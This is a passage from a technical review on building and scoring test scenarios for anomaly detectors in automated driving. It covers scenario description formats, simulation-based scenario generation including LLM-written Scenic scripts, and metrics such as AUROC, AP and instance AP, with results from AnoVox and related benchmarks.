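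Categories are much better at revealing what a dataset lacks. If a category is empty, the dataset has no example of that type, and a tester can see this without knowing any frequencies. Sorting AnoVox by category shows 178 entries at the object level, a single manoeuvre at the scenario level and nothing at the sensor level. A tester who only counted scenarios would see that AnoVox is large and might overlook these gaps.

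Testers can also use an empty category to help decide what to add. In their 2023 paper on world models, Bogdoll and colleagues describe how to insert anomalies from each level into simulated test data. They propose disturbing the sensor data for the sensor layer, changing the region, weather or time of day for domain shifts, inserting unknown objects or misplaced known ones for the object and scene levels, and defining unusual behaviour for the scenario level. They add that levels can be combined, as they were on the freeway.

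A coverage claim is easier to check if it refers to a logical scenario. A claim such as "We ran 2,000 random scenarios from these 13 ranges, with these weights" is modest, but another laboratory can repeat the test, criticize the ranges and notice that the patrol car is missing.

### What the description languages lacked

Such a claim requires a file format that records both the scenario and what makes it unusual. In *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), Bogdoll and colleagues reviewed the existing formats and found none that did both.

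| Format | What it describes | What it lacked for corner cases |
|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS model | Scenes in six layers, at all three levels from functional to concrete | A way to mark the corner case |
| OpenSCENARIO, with OpenDRIVE for roads and OpenCRG for road surfaces | Concrete scenarios with several actors and the order of their actions | A driver model and advanced vehicle motion |
| Ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of things and their relations | Road layout, actors and their intentions, in as much detail as the designer wants | An established way to describe corner cases |
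| Operational design domain | The conditions in which a system is meant to drive | Most corner cases, since they fall outside those conditions |
| Zwicky boxes, which list the possible values of each feature | Unusual combinations of listed values | Anything that depends on the order of events |

The missing driver model matters for anomaly detectors because the simulator has to supply one, and a different driving program can itself be a departure from normal behaviour, as the rerouted vehicles in AnoVox showed. Zwicky boxes also have a practical weakness, because a box can combine "night", "cones" and "van" but can't express that the van brakes after the test car has passed the first cone.

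Bogdoll and colleagues also found that the languages then used for testing gave too little information about which corner cases a set of scenarios covered. They proposed an add-on that would attach a level, a type and a machine-readable description to each scenario. Software could then search a dataset for particular corner cases, determine which ones the dataset contained and generate the missing ones.

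One example shows an advantage of the proposed description over labelling single images. A turning car briefly hides a pedestrian at a junction. An image label would omit the pedestrian from the frame in which they are hidden, while the proposed description keeps their entry and changes "visible" to false, so a detector's alarm about the hidden pedestrian would count as correct.

However, the examples were only sketches. The sun-glare example lists a corner-case level and type, winter, a low sun over the road, an oncoming vehicle and a pedestrian walking from left to right. This is still a functional scenario on the three-level scale. To run it, a tester would have to choose the height of the sun, the speeds and the distance to the pedestrian.

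## Producing concrete scenarios in large numbers

Testers can fill in the missing values by hand for one scenario, but a benchmark needs hundreds or thousands. To produce that many, they can write scenarios from expert knowledge, combine parameter values automatically, use an optimizer to search for problematic ones, use a generative model to write or render them, or look for real cases in recordings.

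Most of these methods were developed for testing driving systems, where a scenario is useful if it makes the car fail. Testing an anomaly detector is more demanding because the tester has to know exactly where and when the anomaly appears, and everything else in the scene has to stay within the defined normality.

| Method | Who supplies the idea | How variants arise | Does it run? | Labels | Is the rest of the scene normal? |
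|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Experts | New scripts, or merging old ones | Yes, after conversion | From the simulator | Only if the script uses normal entries |
| Parameter variation | The author of the base scenario | Combining listed values | Usually | From the simulator | Yes, if the values come from the definition of normality |
| Search | The author of the objective, usually a collision | Changing movements step by step | Yes | Positions known, abnormality not | Not guaranteed |
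| Language model | The author of the description | New descriptions or ranges of values | Often not | From the simulator | Needs checking |
| Image or world model | The author of the prompt, or a recording | Repeated sampling | Needs no script, but may ignore the request | Usually added afterwards | Hard to check |
| Mining of recordings | Real traffic | More recordings | It already happened | Added afterwards | Usually, but the event may also be in the training data |

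### Expert knowledge in an ontology

Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, built a system that converts expert knowledge into files for the CARLA simulator. Its core is a master ontology, a formal vocabulary with 100 classes, such as vehicles, weather and triggers. The ontology also has 683 axioms that define how the classes fit together and 67 ready-made individuals, or instances of those classes, such as a default test car with cameras. Most of the classes follow the OpenSCENARIO format, and the others record the corner-case level.

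Producing a scenario takes four steps:

1. A person writes a short script with functions for adding a pedestrian, fog, a start trigger and so on. This requires no knowledge of ontologies.
2. The software copies the master ontology, adds the individuals that the script asks for and links them. The result is a scenario ontology, which describes one scenario.
3. A conversion program turns the scenario ontology into an OpenSCENARIO file.
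4. CARLA runs the file.

In one example, the test car drives into dense fog. The script gives the car a starting position and speed in the default weather. It then defines an action that changes the weather to fog and a trigger that starts this action once the car has travelled a certain distance. OpenSCENARIO also requires the action to be nested inside a story, an act and a manoeuvre. Of the 94 individuals in the finished scenario ontology, 67 come from the master ontology and only 27 are new.

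Bogdoll and colleagues took their ideas from the literature, dashcam and other traffic videos, and brainstorming sessions. They narrowed these down to eight scenarios and made two more by merging existing ones.

| Level | What happens | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The camera has a dead pixel | Not given |
| Domain | The car drives into dense fog | 94 |
| Object | A vending machine falls onto the road | 93 |
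| Scene | Traffic signs fall onto the road | 111 |
| Scene | A crowd runs in front of the car | 164 |
| Scenario | A cyclist makes unexpected manoeuvres in the opposite lane | 94 |
| Scenario | Another car cuts in closely | 104 |
| Scenario | A pedestrian suddenly runs in front of the car | 95 |
| Scene and scenario | The crowd and the cyclist | 156 |
| Scenario | The cyclist and a pedestrian | 122 |

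All ten worked in simulation, although the dead pixel needed a separate script started by hand. None of the ten shows a physical-level case such as glare, although Bogdoll and colleagues describe the set as covering all corner-case levels. They also leave physical-level cases to separate scripts.

They call the method scalable, which is true of converting the files but not yet of coming up with scenarios. A person wrote each of the eight base scenarios, and the paper leaves automatic variation to future work. Scenarios that share the same environment can be merged automatically, and eight scenarios would allow up to 28 pairs. But a merged pair contains only what was already in its two scenarios, and if a detector scores whole frames, the tester can't tell whether the cyclist or the pedestrian caused the alarm.

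The scenarios were also limited to 3D objects already in CARLA, because adding others caused compilation problems. This matters for testing with unknown objects, because an object from CARLA's library, such as a vending machine, may also appear in the simulated towns used for training. AnoVox later overcame this limitation with a custom version of CARLA.

For anomaly detection, the main advantage is that the file lists everything the designer put into the scene. A tester can compare the entries with the definition of normality and see, for example, that fog is the only weather condition outside that definition. The trigger also shows when the anomaly starts. Scripted actors need more care, because a scripted cyclist may not move like the cyclists in the training data even before the unexpected manoeuvre.

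### Combining parameter values

Once someone has written a base scenario, software can change its values. AnoVox varies the weather, time of day and choice of object. The full set of combinations quickly becomes too large, so the tester needs a rule for choosing among them.

Pairwise testing requires that every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other parameter. Suppose a tester varies the weather, the object, its position in the lane and the car's speed, with three values each. There are 81 combinations, but nine scenarios cover all the pairs:

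| Scenario | Weather | Object | Position in lane | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear noon | Cow | Left | 30 |
| 2 | Clear noon | Television | Centre | 40 |
| 3 | Clear noon | Statue | Right | 50 |
| 4 | Soft rain at noon | Cow | Centre | 50 |
| 5 | Soft rain at noon | Television | Right | 30 |
| 6 | Soft rain at noon | Statue | Left | 40 |
| 7 | Wet sunset | Cow | Right | 40 |
| 8 | Wet sunset | Television | Left | 50 |
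| 9 | Wet sunset | Statue | Centre | 30 |

If a detector always misses televisions on a wet road at sunset, scenario 8 will reveal the fault. The tester then has to change one value at a time to find out which of the four values mattered. But if the detector misses televisions at sunset only when they are on the right of the lane, none of the nine scenarios will reveal it. The nine scenarios contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so a fault that depends on three particular values has a one-in-three chance of showing up.

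The saving grows with the number of parameters, because the minimum number of scenarios depends only on the two parameters with the most values. AnoVox's software can place 153 objects in eight towns under 14 weather presets. Adding ten positions and five speeds gives 856,800 combinations. Covering every pair of values takes only 153 × 14 = 2,142 scenarios, or about 12 hours of driving at 20 seconds each.

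Tables like the one above are called covering arrays. In their 2021 review of corner-case descriptions, Bogdoll and colleagues cite a method by Tuncali and colleagues that combines covering arrays with a search for violated requirements. Like a Zwicky box, a covering array can't express the order of events, so the base scenario has to supply that order, and the array can then vary the timing.

This method makes it easiest to keep the rest of the scene normal, because the tester takes every value except the anomaly from the lists that define normality. The tester then only has to check for side effects such as rerouted traffic.

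### Searching for collisions

An optimizer can find values that nobody thought of. It runs a scenario, measures how close it came to a chosen goal, slightly changes the movements of other road users, and runs the scenario again.

Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, start with ordinary CARLA traffic and change the steering and acceleration of up to four other cars. The search tries to make this cost as small as possible:

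$$C = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(s_t^0, s_t^i) + \lambda_1\,\phi_{\text{col}} + \lambda_2\,\phi_{\text{dev}}$$

Here $d(s_t^0, s_t^i)$ is the distance between the test car and car $i$ at time $t$, and $T$ is the last time step. The first term rewards a car for staying close to the test car. The term $\phi_{\text{col}}$ penalizes the other cars for getting too close to one another, and $\phi_{\text{dev}}$ penalizes them for leaving the road. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

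Most earlier methods change the values, observe the result and guess the next change. KING instead uses a simple mathematical model of how a car moves to calculate which change in steering or acceleration will reduce the objective function. In 240 trials, each with three minutes of computing time, it caused a valid collision in 82.5%, compared with 68.3% for the best older method and 66.7% for random search.

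The cost function has no term for abnormality, so the search finds dangerous scenarios whether or not they are abnormal. It would not favour a scenario in which a car drives in circles 50 metres away, although an anomaly detector should flag that car.

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, tried to keep the traffic realistic. Their method, STRIVE, starts from recorded drives in nuScenes and uses a network that has learned how traffic moves in that dataset. The search pays a penalty for unlikely movements:

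$$L_{\text{prior}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p(z_i)$$

$N$ is the number of other cars, $z_i$ is a compressed description of how car $i$ moves, and $p(z_i)$ is its probability under the traffic network. The weight $w_i$ is close to 0 for a car that is about to hit the test car and close to 1 for cars that stay away. Rempe and colleagues exempted the car about to collide because nuScenes contains no collisions, and a large penalty on every car made it difficult to produce any in the search.

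This is close to what an anomaly test needs, since one car can behave abnormally while the others stay near the training data. But the search can still alter every car's movements, and the penalty discourages unusual movements without preventing them. STRIVE also measures how unusual a movement is relative to the traffic in nuScenes, so a tester would have to retrain the traffic network on the detector's own training set.

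STRIVE made a simple rule-based driving program collide in 27.4% of the scenarios, up from 1.2% before the search. It then looked for a path that would have avoided each collision and found one in 86.8% of cases. For KING, a rule-based expert driver could find no solution to about 20% of the scenarios in the densest traffic. Unavoidable collisions are useless for judging a driving system, but they can still be valid test cases for an anomaly detector, which only has to detect that something is wrong.

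In scenarios from KING and STRIVE, any car whose movement the optimizer has changed may no longer behave normally, even if it never comes near the collision. AnoVox's training traffic follows CARLA's autopilot, whereas an optimized car follows whatever steering the search produced. The tester would therefore have to compare each changed track with the training data before labelling it normal or abnormal. The same difficulty led Bogdoll and colleagues to script AnoVox's braking scenarios instead of searching for anomalies.

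Scenarios found by search are also specific to the system used in the search. Hanselmann and colleagues tested a driving network on held-out scenarios in which KING had made it collide every time. After further training on ordinary traffic alone, the network collided in only 57% of them, partly because it drove somewhat differently. Similarly, searching for anomalies that one detector misses would help that detector's developers, but would make a comparison unfair, because the other detectors would be tested on anomalies not selected for their weaknesses.

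### Scripts written by language models

Language models can write scenario scripts in place of a person. In *David vs. Goliath*, Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) gave several models 30 written descriptions and asked for programs in Scenic, a driving-scenario language that allows a range in place of a single value. Eleven experts then rated the simulations from five models.

| Model | Descriptions that produced a simulation, of 30 |
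|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 23 |

GPT-4o got the best rating of the models, 52.8 out of 100, while the reference scenarios got 93.8. The small Qwen model produced more simulations than GPT-4o, but often left out important elements or added unwanted ones. The fact that a script runs is therefore weak evidence that it shows what the tester asked for. The models also did much worse on harder descriptions. Their combined ratings were 337 out of 500 for the easy ones and 120 for the hard ones.

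*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) got better results by having the model write the program in pieces. The model first sorts the description into spatial relations, the test car's behaviour, other objects and restrictions, then writes the code for each part in turn, using the earlier parts and similar examples from a database. The test used 123 descriptions from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and CARLA's driving challenge. All three methods in the table used the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

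| Method | Ran in the simulator (%) | Match with the description, where it ran (%) | Both combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4 | 76.1 | 58.2 |
| ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code | 30.1 | 36.7 | 11.0 |
| NL2Scenic, Bauerfeind and colleagues' method | 16.3 | 66.8 | 10.9 |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it doesn't mean that 58% of the scenarios were right. A human evaluator scored each scenario's road, traffic signs, temporary changes, objects and surroundings separately, so a scenario with one serious mistake could still get a high average. For Chat2Scenic, the weather and time of day matched in 96% of cases and the road in 91%, but the static and moving objects matched in only 58%. Errors in the objects do the most harm in an anomaly test, because the anomaly is usually an object or its movement.

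Stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies, so the reported success rates are probably out of date. Better models will not remove the need to check what a script shows. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that scenarios can have valid syntax and still be implausible. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) uses a stricter definition of success, which requires a script to run and to cause the type of collision the prompt requested.

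Running scripts in the newer OpenSCENARIO 2 language has also been a bottleneck, according to *OSC2Runner* (2026), which presents software that runs them in CARLA.

*Txt2Sce* (2025) describes more thorough checking. The system turns accident reports into OpenSCENARIO files, but produces no file if the report lacks critical information. Software then checks the file's format, and a simulation shows whether the objects, positions and order of events match the report. Three authors reviewed every starting scenario with a checklist and corrected the language model's misreadings by hand.

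If a description doesn't mention the town, the weather or the test car, Chat2Scenic uses CARLA's Town 5, clear weather at noon and a Lincoln MKZ. These defaults happen to fit AnoVox's definition of normality. A tester could replace them with random choices from the normal lists, which would add variety without adding anomalies.

### Images and videos from generative models

Other generative models produce the sensor data directly. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model (a network that builds up an image by removing noise) to insert an object into a real camera and lidar recording. The user supplies one picture of the object and a three-dimensional box that sets its position and size. The box also serves as a rough label, but a detector that scores every pixel needs an exact outline. Xia and colleagues get one by generating the object separately, extracting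 its outline and then blending the object into the street scene.

Both approaches are meant to avoid a weakness that Liu and colleagues describe in *ClimaOoD*. Objects generated from a text prompt look varied but often don't fit the geometry of the scene. A detector might then flag a cow as an anomaly because its hooves don't touch the road.

World models can generate whole drives. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's model generates matching camera and lidar data, and its published examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck that blocks the road facing the wrong way. Engineers can control a scene with text, a road layout or the test car's actions. They can also start from a real event or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

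This is probably the easiest way to get an elephant onto a realistic street, but Waymo's announcement gives no success rates and doesn't mention labels. Someone would still have to outline the elephant in each frame and check that nothing else in the generated street was odd. In *WorldLens* (2025), six other world models received average ratings of only 2.3 to 2.6 out of 10 for physical plausibility. Background cars that melt into each other, for example, would be unlabelled anomalies.

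Generating many videos and waiting for a rare event doesn't work well either. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven world models up to two seconds of real video from each of 200 recorded drives. Each model generated 16 versions of the next six seconds, and the researchers measured quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead. If each kind of future were as common in the generated videos as in reality, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places in a ranking of the real and generated values, so it would be the lowest or highest in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8%. Instead, it fell outside the range of the generated values in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model.

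In one example, the vehicle ahead braked in reality but in none of the 16 videos generated by Orbis 2, the model with the lowest rate. A tester who wants a braking vehicle from such a model should therefore ask for it explicitly and shouldn't use the generated videos to estimate how often vehicles brake.

*DriveOddsBench* also suggests two precautions for anomaly tests. The first is to check for a visible jump where the real video ends and the generated video begins. Such jumps affected 14.9% of the clips from one model and at most 2.2% from the others. In an anomaly test, each jump would be another unlabelled anomaly. The second is to pass the real videos through each model's own image compression before measuring them, so that real and generated clips have the same compression flaws. The normal clips in an anomaly test need the same treatment, because a detector could otherwise score well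 by recognizing generated video.

### Real cases from fleet recordings

Recordings contain events that no expert would have put in a script. Waymo announced that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver. An event that happens once in a million miles would have occurred about 200 times in that distance, but someone has to find those occurrences in the recordings.

One way is to search with a rule. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 drives for *DriveOddsBench* with rules that match situations such as a braking vehicle ahead or oncoming traffic. The rules used only information from before the models took over, so the outcome couldn't influence the choice. A tester looking for anomalies has to select by outcome instead, for example by taking every clip in which the vehicle ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s². The test then also needs clips that begin the same way but continue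 normally. Otherwise a detector could score well by flagging every vehicle that drives close ahead.

Bogdoll and colleagues suggest using machine-readable corner-case descriptions as triggers, so that a car in a fleet saves a recording when its surroundings match one of them. This avoids storing everything, but neither a trigger nor a search rule can find an event that nobody has described. An anomaly detector can search without such descriptions, as in CODA's automated proposals, but it will miss whatever it classifies as normal. If the tester later uses the clips it found to judge similar detectors, the test will leave out the cases that they all miss.

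Mined cases are realistic, and the rest of the scene usually comes from the same streets and cameras as the training data, so the event may already be in the training set. The tester has to remove the clip, the minutes around it and any recordings of the same event by other cars from the training set, and retrain the detector if it was already trained on them.

A mined case is also only one example. The tester can create variants by rebuilding it in a simulator and changing the gap, the weather or the timing.

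### A procedure that combines the methods

The methods work best on different parts of the job. Recordings and experts are good sources of ideas. For example, a fleet car might record a ladder falling off a van. Language models can draft scripts quickly, and parameter variation produces many versions without leaving the normality.

1. Write the event down in a few sentences and name the intended anomaly, which here is the ladder. Remove the recording from the training data, and search the rest for other ladders.
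2. Have a language model draft the script, and have an engineer correct it. This happens only once per idea, so a careful review is affordable.
3. Divide the parameters into two groups. The moment of the fall and the place where the ladder lands belong to the anomaly. The town, the weather, the traffic and the driving programs belong to the surroundings, and their values must come from the definition of normality.
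4. Generate a set of scenarios that covers all pairs of values, and add random combinations to catch some of the faults that depend on three or more values.
5. Use search only on the anomaly's own parameters, for instance to find the fall that gives the car the least warning. Leave all other vehicles on their usual driving program, and don't let the search use any detector that will take part in the comparison.
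6. Render everything in the simulator that produced the training data. Render each scenario a second time without the ladder.

With 100 ideas and nine versions of each, this gives 900 scenarios from 100 reviewed scripts. Software can do most of the checking on the 900, using the simulator's record of where everything was. Each scenario has to pass these checks:

- It runs to the end, and the ladder comes into view.
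- The events happen in the order that the description gives.
- The label covers the ladder in every frame where it is visible. If the training data contains no ladders, that includes the frames in which it is still on the van's roof.
- The anomaly really is absent from the training data. For a behaviour, this means comparing numbers, such as the van's braking with the hardest braking in training.
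- The weather, the driving programs and the movements of all other vehicles stay within the normality. The clip ends before the test car hits the ladder.
- The version without the ladder would be acceptable as normal training data.

The tester should record which scenarios fail and why, because the failures are unlikely to be random. Bauerfeind and colleagues' models performed worst on the hardest descriptions. If a tester deletes every script that doesn't run, the remaining set will contain too many quiet streets with a single object and too few busy junctions.

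## Scoring detectors and reading the results

After a detector has run on the scenarios, the tester has a score for every pixel, lidar point or frame, and a label marking it as normal or anomalous. A benchmark condenses these scores and labels into a few numbers. The ranking of two detectors can change depending on which number the benchmark uses, which parts of the image it counts, and whether it counts pixels, cubes of space or whole objects.

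### The usual measures

A threshold sorts the items into four groups. True positives (TP) are anomalous items that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are those it misses. False positives (FP) are normal items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are those it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

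Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. Most published measures combine these ratios.

| Measure | Definition | What a good value can hide |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate | A flood of false alarms when anomalies are rare |
| AP | Area under the curve of precision against recall | Some anomalies that the detector can hardly find at all |
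| FPR95 | False-positive rate at 95% recall | Weak performance at every other threshold |
| F1 | $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$ | A threshold chosen with the test answers in hand |
| Per-region overlap | Share of each labelled region that the flagged area covers, averaged over regions | False alarms elsewhere in the image |
| Instance AP | AP for whole objects, where a detection counts only if its outline fits well enough | Failure on object sizes that are rare in the test |

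Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%, an FPR95 of 95% and an AP equal to the share of anomalous items.

AUROC and AP can rank detectors differently. Yan and Elger list results for the 100 public images of FS Lost and Found. SML, which works from the network's confidence, has an AUROC of 96.9% and an AP of 36.6%. RbA has a slightly lower AUROC (96.4%) but a much higher AP (61.0%). There are so many normal pixels that thousands of false alarms barely change the false-positive rate, which AUROC uses, but greatly reduce precision, which AP uses.

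Per-region overlap gives a small region the same weight as a large one, which is useful when anomalies vary in size. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods, most of them developed for industrial inspection, on images from AnoVox. With the same underlying network, two of the methods had overlaps of 94% and 91% but pixel APs of 68% and 16%, so the second covered the anomalies almost as well but also gave high scores to a lot of ordinary street.

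F1 depends on how and when the threshold is chosen. Genilotti and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set, which is common in their field but impossible in a car. Roessler's bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe, *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection on Camera and Lidar Data with 3D Voxel Representation* (2023), averaged F1 over eleven fixed thresholds on AnoVox images. The two sets of F1 scores aren't comparable, even though they come from the same simulator.

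### How rarity lowers precision

STU's validation data shows how rare anomalies can be even in a test built around them. Zhang and colleagues count 193,879,969 lidar points in its 1,960 scans, of which 87,499 are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flags only 1% of the normal ones. It then flags 83,124 anomalous points and about 1.94 million normal ones:

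$$\text{precision}=\frac{83{,}124}{83{,}124+1{,}937{,}925}\approx 4\%$$

For half of its alarms to be correct at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.043% of normal points.

With $\pi$ as the share of anomalous items, $r$ as recall and $f$ as the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Precision, F1 and AP depend on the proportion of anomalies in the test data, so a benchmark score doesn't carry over directly to the road. A tester can estimate precision on the road from the detector's recall, its false-positive rate and how often anomalies occur there. In AnoVox, 14.8% of the camera frames in the strange-object scenarios show an anomaly. A detector that classifies whole frames with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 94% on those scenarios. If only one frame in 100,000 showed an anomaly,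 a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.1%.

The next table shows how differently the measures rank detectors on the STU data. The last column gives the number of normal points that each detector flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones.

| Detector | AUROC (%) | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) | Normal points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REL | 97.1 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 22.5 million |
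| LIDO | 95.1 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 67.5 million |
| ReinSeg | 97.2 | 35.7 | 10.6 | 20.6 million |
| ReinSeg, with the lidar network left trainable | 91.0 | 40.0 | 51.8 | 100.4 million |

REL and ReinSeg have almost the same AUROC, but ReinSeg's AP is more than three times as high. LIDO has a higher AP than REL but a much worse FPR95. The variant in the last row has the highest AP, but it flags half of the normal points at 95% recall. Zhang and colleagues kept the lidar network fixed in their final version.

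Which measure matters more depends on the job. Someone who searches recordings and checks only the highest-ranked alarms would do well with the detector in the last row. A moving car has to find nearly every object, so it needs a detector that still works at high recall. ReinSeg is the best of the four for that, but at 95% recall it flags about 250 normal points for each anomalous one. A car would group neighbouring points into objects before reacting, which would remove some of these false alarms, but point scores don't show how many.

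### Counting pixels or objects

Pixel measures give more weight to large objects. An anomaly that fills 40% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel image covers about as many pixels as 368 objects of 1,000 pixels each. If a test set contains all of these, a detector that finds only the large anomaly still catches about half of the anomalous pixels.

Nekrasov and colleagues made *OoDIS* to remove this bias. They relabelled the anomalies in existing test sets one by one, which turned the 262 connected regions in RoadAnomaly21 into 739 objects, because animals in a flock had been merged. A detector has to give each object its own outline and a confidence value. The score then takes these steps:

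1. Divide the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area that they cover together. This is the overlap.
2. Count the prediction as correct if the overlap reaches a limit, such as 50%.
3. Vary the confidence threshold and compute the area under the precision-recall curve. With the 50% limit, the result is called AP50.
4. Repeat for limits of 55%, 60% and so on up to 95%, and average the ten results. This average is the instance AP.

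Instance scores can be much lower than pixel scores. Delić and colleagues report that SAFe has a pixel AP of 95.9% but an instance AP of 17.7% on RoadAnomaly21, and 95.5% and 41.7% on RoadObstacle21. Some of the gap comes from strict overlap requirements, since AP50, which requires only 50% overlap, is 66.7% on RoadObstacle21. Even under AP50, a sheep detected with 45% overlap counts as both a miss and a false alarm. This may be too harsh for a car that only has to avoid the sheep, so the more lenient AP50 is probably the more useful instance score for driving.

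Averages over all objects can also be misleading. Nekrasov and colleagues split the instance AP of two detectors by object size:

| Object size in pixels | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| Over 10,000 | 17.4 | 32.2 |
| All objects | 25.2 | 13.7 |

UGainS is far ahead overall, but Mask2Anomaly is much better on large objects, which are often the closest ones. *OoDIS* also reports the number of predictions per image, because a detector can raise its recall by guessing many times. In the bounding-box task, UGainS made about 12 predictions per image, and its average recall was only 41% even with up to 100 allowed.

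### Counting the road or the whole image

Many road-hazard tests score detectors only on the road area and ignore buildings, trees and sky. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) measured what this leaves out by running two versions of PixOOD on the 1,203 test images of Lost and Found and scoring them first on the road area, then on the whole image.

| Version of PixOOD | AP, road area | AP, whole image | FPR95, road area | FPR95, whole image |
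|---|---|---|---|---|
| With DINOv2 | 87.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 70.5 |
| With DINOv3 | 78.9 | 0.3 | 14.6 | 62.1 |

Both tests use the same detectors and images. AP collapses because the detectors give high scores to things beside and above the road, and the usual test doesn't penalize those scores. The ranking of the two versions also changes, but an AP of 0.2% or 0.3% is too low to show which is better.

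De Martino and colleagues treat the Lost and Found labels as complete, although the labels cover only the objects and, roughly, the road. When the whole image is scored, everything unlabeled counts as normal, including any roadside object that Cityscapes has no class for. Some of the "false" alarms may therefore be correct, and the true AP for the whole image is probably higher than 0.2%.

ISSU provides a better check because its labels cover known classes as well as anomalies. In Delić and colleagues' results, PixOOD trained on ISSU has an AP of 93.1% on the road and 20.3% on the whole image. That drop of 72.8 points is still large, though smaller than the one on Lost and Found. SAFe and RbA both score 95.8% on the road, but on the whole image RbA scores 79.1% and SAFe 58.8%.

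A road-only score is reasonable if other software in the car reliably finds the road and discards alarms elsewhere. The test should then include that software, including its mistakes. If the software leaves a crate out of the road area because the crate doesn't look like road, it will discard any alarm the detector raises there.

### RbA and REAL on AnoVox

AnoVox's evaluation converts all scores to voxels, which are half-metre cubes of space, so that camera and lidar detectors can be compared on the same scale. Converting camera scores requires a distance for every pixel, which the simulator supplies exactly. Each voxel takes its label from the labelled point nearest its centre, so a small object can be missing from the voxel labels.

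Bogdoll and colleagues trained the camera detector RbA and the lidar detector REAL without any anomalies. RbA reached an AP of 0.7% and REAL 0.14%. Both had an FPR95 of 100%, meaning that a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous cubes also flagged every normal cube. Random scores would give a lower FPR95. On earlier benchmarks, RbA's FPR95 had been below 12%.

Roessler gives the same voxel scores for RbA and also scores the same output in pixels. His test set has ten scenes with 185 frames each, and 340 of the 1,850 frames show an anomaly. He also trained two other versions of RbA on streets without traffic. The table gives AP in per cent. The last row shows the AP that guessing would achieve. Its values for all 1,850 frames are estimated from the share of frames that show an anomaly.

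| Training images for RbA | Pixels, anomalous frames | Voxels, anomalous frames | Pixels, all frames | Voxels, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,975 with traffic (the published version) | 8.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 2,975 without traffic | 21.6 | 1.4 | 11.8 | 0.5 |
| 19,130 without traffic | 25.0 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Guessing | 4.2 | 0.14 | about 0.8 | about 0.03 |

Converting pixels to voxels lowers the published version's AP by more than a factor of ten. A nearby object fills many pixels but only a few voxels, so anomalies make up a much smaller share of the voxels. Roessler considers this the most likely reason for the drop, though not necessarily the only one. Shrinking the voxels to 20-centimetre cubes raised the published version's AP only from 0.7% to 0.9%.

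The voxels don't fully explain the poor results, because RbA did badly in pixels too. Bogdoll and colleagues also blame the shared graphics engine and AnoVox's definition of anomalies as things absent from the training data. The thesis suggests more ordinary causes. RbA usually flagged the test car's own bonnet, and the mask Roessler used to remove it didn't always fit. The test scenes also had no other traffic, whereas the published version of RbA, which did worst of the three, was trained on images with traffic.

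REAL's result is even harder to interpret. Bogdoll and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of unknown objects in training, but Roessler had trained REAL on different frames and got scores that looked random. He suspected that a newer version of a software library had changed the network. If the published run had the same fault, its 0.14% is weak evidence about REAL or lidar.

### AD4AD: eight more methods on AnoVox

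Genilotti and colleagues got much higher scores in 2026. They used 1,850 AnoVox frames from ten scenes, trained only on normal images without class labels, and scored both whole images and pixels. Each method uses features from a network pretrained on general images. The table shows the scores, in per cent, for six of the eight methods with one such network, DeiT-Small.

| Method | Image AUROC | Image F1 | Pixel AUROC | Pixel AP |
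|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 100 | 94 | 99 | 66 |
| PaDiM | 99 | 91 | 99 | 46 |
| FastFlow | 100 | 97 | 98 | 39 |
| PatchCore | 99 | 95 | 77 | 2 |
| CFA | 72 | 48 | 99 | 47 |
| SSNet | 58 | 38 | 67 | 1 |

The first four methods almost perfectly identify which images contain an anomaly, but their pixel AP ranges from 2% to 66%. CFA locates anomalies better than FastFlow but is much worse at detecting whether an image contains one. FastFlow would be good enough for calling a remote assistant, but Dinomaly is the better choice for steering around the object. Even Dinomaly tends to miss distant or tiny objects, and its anomaly maps can be wrong on curves.

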